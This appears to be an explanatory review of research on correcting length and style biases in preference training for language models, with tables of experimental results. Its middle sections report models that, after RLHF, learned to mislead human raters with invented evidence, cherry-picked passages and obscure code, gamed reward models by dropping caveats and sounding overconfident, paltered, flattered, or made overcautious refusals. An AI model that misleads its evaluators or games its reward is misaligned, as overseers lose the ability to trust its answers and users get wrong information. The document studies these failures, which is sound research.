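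The researchers could make this check because they had planted the biases. They knew that a first name doesn't make an answer better, how biased each rater was, and what rate an unbiased model should have. With real votes on length, they would know none of these things, so they couldn't tell whether removing half of the lengthening was too little, too much or right.

The artificial raters voted according to the same formula that BA-DPO assumes, so the experiment shows only that the method works when the formula is true. Real raters may respond to length differently for each question, or look less carefully at quality when an answer is long. The developer must also name every relevant feature. When the researchers named only gender, the model kept its racial preference at 99%, and the correction removed 28% of the shift in gender.

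### Real votes on length and formatting

Ferrara and colleagues tested human preferences using 30,847 votes from MultiPref, after removing ties. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer answer won 73% of the time, which is 0.99 in log-odds.

The researchers couldn't say how long the answers should have been, so they added another measure, the held-out gap. They measured how accurately the trained model's rewards predicted new votes on pairs where one answer was much longer, then subtracted the accuracy on the remaining pairs. A large positive gap suggests that the model relies on length.

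| Model | Method | Average tokens | Lengthening removed | Held-out gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.5 billion parameters) | Before preference training | 289 | – | – |
| Small | DPO | 385 | – | 12.6 |
| Small | BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Small | R-DPO | 311 | 77% | −4.0 |
| Large (8 billion parameters) | Before preference training | 310 | – | – |
| Large | DPO | 378 | – | 9.5 |
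| Large | BA-DPO, pooled | 344 | 50% | 3.4 |
| Large | R-DPO | 317 | 89% | −3.8 |

R-DPO removed more of the lengthening, but Ferrara and colleagues argue that it overcorrected, because its gap became negative. They had already lowered its strength from what they give as the published value. At that value, answers shrank to 138 tokens, and the judge rated them below the starting model's.

It is unclear why BA-DPO removed only half. One possible reason is that an answer with 1.4 times as many words as its rival counts as equal in length, so the model can still learn from any preference for it. Another is that the estimated bias, around 0.8 for the small model, was below the 0.99 in the raw votes.

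A gap of zero may also be the wrong goal. If long answers in these data are often better and raters notice, their votes are easier to predict when lengths differ, so a good model should have a positive gap. A target of zero assumes that the raters' shared preference for length is all bias, and the researchers accept that assumption when they declare length as the feature to remove.

The raw preference for Markdown formatting was just as strong, at 0.98 in log-odds. But DPO raised the small model's Markdown use only from 58% to 62%, a change within the variation between runs. BA-DPO returned it to 58 or 59%, almost completely closing a gap of 6.6 points. On the larger model, BA-DPO halved the gap.

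### What counts as success

The papers use several measures of success, and only some of them need an answer key.

| Measure | Needs an answer key? | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, or correlation of reward with length | No | The correction also removed credit for useful detail |
| Agreement with held-out votes | No | The votes contain the bias |
| Win rate according to an LLM judge | No | The judge has the same bias, or another one |
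| Held-out gap | No | Raters were right to prefer the longer answers |
| Removal of planted biases | No, but the biases must be known | Real raters don't follow the assumed formula |
| Accuracy on RewardBench | Yes, a designated better answer in each pair | Length is related to quality differently in ordinary use |
| Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks | Yes | Knowledge survived training, but open-ended answers became less accurate |

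Win rates and benchmark scores can change in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues chose DPO training pairs using either the original or the corrected rewards, then measured the resulting models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and their average scores on eight benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics and general knowledge.

| Language model | Measure | Before DPO | Original reward | Length penalty | Fitted curve |
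|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Win rate | 23.9 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Benchmarks | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Win rate | 47.0 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Benchmarks | 63.7 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.3 |

According to the judge, preference training made both models much better, and correcting for length made them better still. But on the benchmarks, every trained version did worse than the model it started from, and the corrections recovered only part of the loss. The win rate also somewhat favours the corrected models because it discounts length too.

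*ODIN* found little difference between the methods on benchmarks. When responses averaged 230 tokens, models trained with the two-part reward scored 49.86 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 34.64 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Models trained with the ordinary reward scored 49.85 and 33.90. The researchers had expected the training only to preserve such abilities, since they come mostly from earlier training on large amounts of text.

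Ferrara and colleagues measured quality with a reward model and found that BA-DPO didn't reduce it when they could remove the feature before scoring, as with names and Markdown. Length can't be removed this way, and on the larger model their judge gave higher scores to methods with longer answers. BA-DPO's lower score (6.1, against 6.5 for DPO) could therefore reflect either worse answers or shorter ones.

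Without an answer key, a developer can check whether a correction removed the influence of length, but not whether anything useful remains. Even a reward model that scored answers at random would have no correlation with length and no held-out gap. In an earlier run of the MultiPref experiment, the small DPO model correctly predicted 64% of votes when one answer was much longer and 52% of the others. After BA-DPO, those figures were 53% and 52%. The correction removed most of what the model could predict about these raters, and a developer can't tell from the votes how much of that was bias.

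## What happens when a model is trained on corrected feedback

A correction that works on existing answers can fail when a developer trains a language model on the corrected rewards, because the model learns to write new answers and any error left in the reward affects which ones.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain an invented statistic, and the reward model overrates each of them by 2 points. This error hardly affects a test on existing answers, because so few of them contain it. But training multiplies the odds of such an answer by e^(2/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At β = 0.5 that is a factor of about 55, which raises their share from 1% to 36%. A correction for length would not remove this error.

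### Raters judging a trained model's answers

Human judgment can fail in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could spot a language model's wrong answers before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used two tasks, each with an answer key. In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

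For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers on the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After each person judged ten practice arguments, the researchers dropped those who were too inaccurate, especially those who blindly agreed with the model, and kept 35. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10 after similar practice.

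These raters had three minutes to check an argument against the passage or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments. No rater saw the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on votes from *Chatbot Arena*. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their raters, who mostly relied on a few simple tests.

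| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Rater errors before training | Rater errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, *Chatbot Arena* votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

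The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but it made the wrong ones more convincing. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rise in approval, which looks like progress.

The raters were still careful after the model was trained. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

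The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test a rater wrote but only 27% of the tests in the dataset. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of those tests, but its error was easy to find because the code was clearly structured.

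Wen and colleagues also trained models with the answer key as the reward. Correctness improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that errors in the reward caused most of the damage. In the reading task, though, this reward did not depend on how well the model argued, so its arguments were often unconvincing even when it was right.

### What this implies for trained raters

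This early result comes from two models with 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than those of 2026. Later work is consistent with it but does not repeat the experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined people's decisions after they had talked to an AI shopping assistant. Before preference training, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) harmed those decisions about equally. After training, paltering did more harm. Raters who have learned to check facts could still miss paltering, because each statement is true.

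LLM judges have a similar weakness. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which a weak LLM judge checked answers against a list of criteria and a language model was trained on its verdicts. When the weak judge newly marked a criterion as met, a panel of stronger judges disagreed 39% of the time at first and 65% later in training.

These findings suggest that a rater's accuracy on one model's answers may not last once a developer trains on that rater's votes. Raters in the programming task often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs. The trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind, so the habit became less useful. Whoever trains the raters would therefore need new practice questions based on the latest model's answers after each round of model training, and someone would have to know which of those answers were wrong.

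Better rater training might have prevented some of the damage, but this study can't show how much because it wasn't designed to test training. It had no untrained comparison group, and its ten practice questions mainly taught people the interface and identified the weakest raters. The people who judged the answers were not the ones whose votes had shaped the reward models. The researchers also didn't retrain the raters on the new model's errors, vary their expertise, or adjust the rewards for style.

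### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues ran a comparable test of an adjusted reward. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Their training method, GRPO, generated four answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. They reduced each score by 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. At each setting, they trained four models with different random seeds for 600 steps each.

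They then tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and asked them to give the probability that each answer was right. They also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. To measure sycophancy, they asked the models whether they were sure and counted how often the answers changed.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
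| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Answers changed when questioned | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The strongest penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the models became more confident and less accurate. Their stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of this. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

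The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*, where correcting for one style feature makes the model exploit another. Caveats add length, so a length penalty discourages them. If the penalty is 8 points per 100 tokens, a 25-token warning that a drug affects some patients differently lowers an answer's score by 2 points. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that reward models also tend to score confident answers higher, so a model gains twice by leaving the warning out.

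This explanation is plausible, but the experiment only partly supports it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model favoured confidence in the trained models' answers, and they didn't count refusals, which could also lower accuracy. The fall in accuracy is clearer, although its size is uncertain. With only four runs, the 95% interval for the 0.41 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

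The researchers also chose the size of the penalty, so the result doesn't show that a correction estimated from votes would cause the same loss of accuracy. With a 4-point penalty, the answers were still significantly shorter than with no penalty, and the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. The experiment used one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

The side effect may differ from model to model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the length penalty of Singhal and colleagues to three other language models and saw overcautious refusals late in training. They gave examples but did not compare the refusal rate with that of models trained without the penalty.

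Length is also related to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts describing conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, though it didn't measurably do so in the training experiment.

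### Why a fixed set of answers can't show the outcome

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers before using it to train a model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always predict whether the correction will succeed, shift the model to another bias, or remove something useful, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer.

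Their proof uses a reward that adds up length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. Only quality has any real value. The correction removes length from the reward. In the test set, length, confidence and quality are unrelated. The proof covers four starting models, which differ only in how the length of their answers correlates with confidence and quality. The table shows the effect of the correction on the trained model at β = 1.

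| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but another style feature changed too |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Worse answers, and another style feature changed |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the first row, the starting model's longer answers tend to be worse, so rewarding length lowered quality and removing that reward raises it. In the last row, the longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length had improved the model for the wrong reason, and the correction removes that improvement. The test set can't distinguish these cases, because its answers, their scores and their true quality are the same in all four rows.

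The paper counts any change in another style feature as a shift, whether the feature becomes more or less common. In the third row, confidence falls. A length correction would raise confidence in this example only if the starting model's longer answers were less confident than its shorter ones, as happens when a model hedges at length.

The theorem shows that a test on fixed answers can mislead, not that it usually does. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the performance of models trained on their rewards. Such a test is useful for choosing between reward models, but a good score is weak evidence that a particular correction worked.

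The proof also requires the test answers to differ from what the starting model would write. If the test answers come from the starting model, a developer who knows β can estimate the outcome of training by giving more weight to the answers it would favour. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained model writes answers that the starting model almost never would, such as ones with a new kind of invented evidence.

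A correction can also change the size of the differences in reward, which rankings don't measure. If it halves all the differences, the reward model still ranks every pair of answers the same way, so its test accuracy doesn't change. But training then behaves as if β had doubled, so the language model stays closer to where it started. A developer could mistake this weaker training for the removal of a bias.

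### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two length corrections on five reward models. Huang and colleagues' method fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. The other method, from *One Bias After Another*, finds the direction in a reward model's internal numbers that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes it. Lamparth and Fein also worked on that paper, so they were comparing their own method with a competing one.

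A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Selecting answers this way is a quick substitute for training because, like training, it favours whatever the reward model overrates. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with an answer key. The table averages the results over the five reward models and ignores whether a correlation was positive or negative.

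| Measure | No correction | Fitted curve | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Correlation of reward with length within a prompt, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Correct answers picked, GSM8K | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

When answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the fitted curve cut the average correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model choosing an answer only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation grew slightly. After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and all five favoured longer ones on GSM8K. These results show that the problem with fitting one curve to different kinds of prompt occurs in real reward models.

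The effects on the chosen answers were mostly small. With the fitted curve, length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected choices ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%. Two reward models did significantly worse and two did significantly better. One reward model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction gave better win rates for four reward models but only 46.2% for the fifth. The researchers tested the curve only at its standard strength, and a weaker correction might have avoided some of the losses.

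### Thirty published works

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting preference training, and none reports enough to show that its correction removed a bias without creating another problem. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the re-tests above. Another 12 report better answers from the trained model but don't measure how a full set of other style features changed. The remaining 13 either don't measure the effect on quality or don't separate it from other changes. No work in the survey measured confidence in the trained model's answers.

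A missing measurement doesn't mean a correction failed. Most of the 12 works with better answers may have had no serious side effects. But the survey casts doubt on some earlier findings. Park and colleagues reported that their length term caused no significant loss in the quality of summaries. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that the loss was significant at one setting, where the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. Each setting had only one training run, so neither conclusion is secure.

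The evidence on *ODIN*, which splits the reward into quality and length, is also mixed. In a later test by Bu and colleagues (2025), models trained with it won 28% of comparisons with ordinary models and lost 31%. However, the ODIN models' answers were shorter in this test, while the original test compared models at equal length.

### What to measure on the trained model's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues propose training a model on the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to choose among many answers, and then comparing length, confidence, sycophancy and true quality with and without the correction. They recommend testing at least two different starting models, because the theorem shows that the same correction can help one and harm another. If quality falls, they also recommend trying weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version helps, the original was too strong,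 and if none helps, the correction is removing something useful.

The paper proves that these measurements are enough to distinguish the outcomes, though this follows almost directly from its definitions. The developer must also list in advance which style features count as bias, and a shift to a feature outside the list would go unnoticed.

Only some of the measurements are possible without an answer key.

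| Measurement on the trained model's answers | Needs an answer key? |
|---|---|
| Length and formatting | No, a script can count them |
| Stated confidence | No, the model can give a probability |
| Whether that confidence is justified | Yes |
| How often the model changes an answer when questioned | No |
| How often it abandons a correct answer | Yes |
| Raters' approval | No, but it can rise while correctness doesn't |
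| True quality | Yes, where quality means correctness |

Without an answer key, the developer in the length-penalty experiment would have missed the 15-point fall in accuracy on TriviaQA. They would have seen answers become 34 tokens shorter and stated confidence rise by 4 points, which could look like the model had learned to be concise. The rise in confidence should still count as a warning, because a length penalty teaches a model no new facts and so doesn't justify more confidence in its answers.

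Testing the model on questions with known answers wouldn't necessarily have revealed the loss either, since accuracy on MMLU didn't fall. To detect such damage, a developer needs questions with known answers that resemble, in subject and form, the questions whose answers nobody can check. If users ask open-ended questions about drug interactions, the test should include open-ended questions about interactions that pharmacists have already settled.

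A developer who checks trained raters with such questions would need to use each new model's answers, because raters who have learned to distrust length may push the model towards another feature they still trust. No experiment described here has tested this by following trained raters through several rounds of model training.
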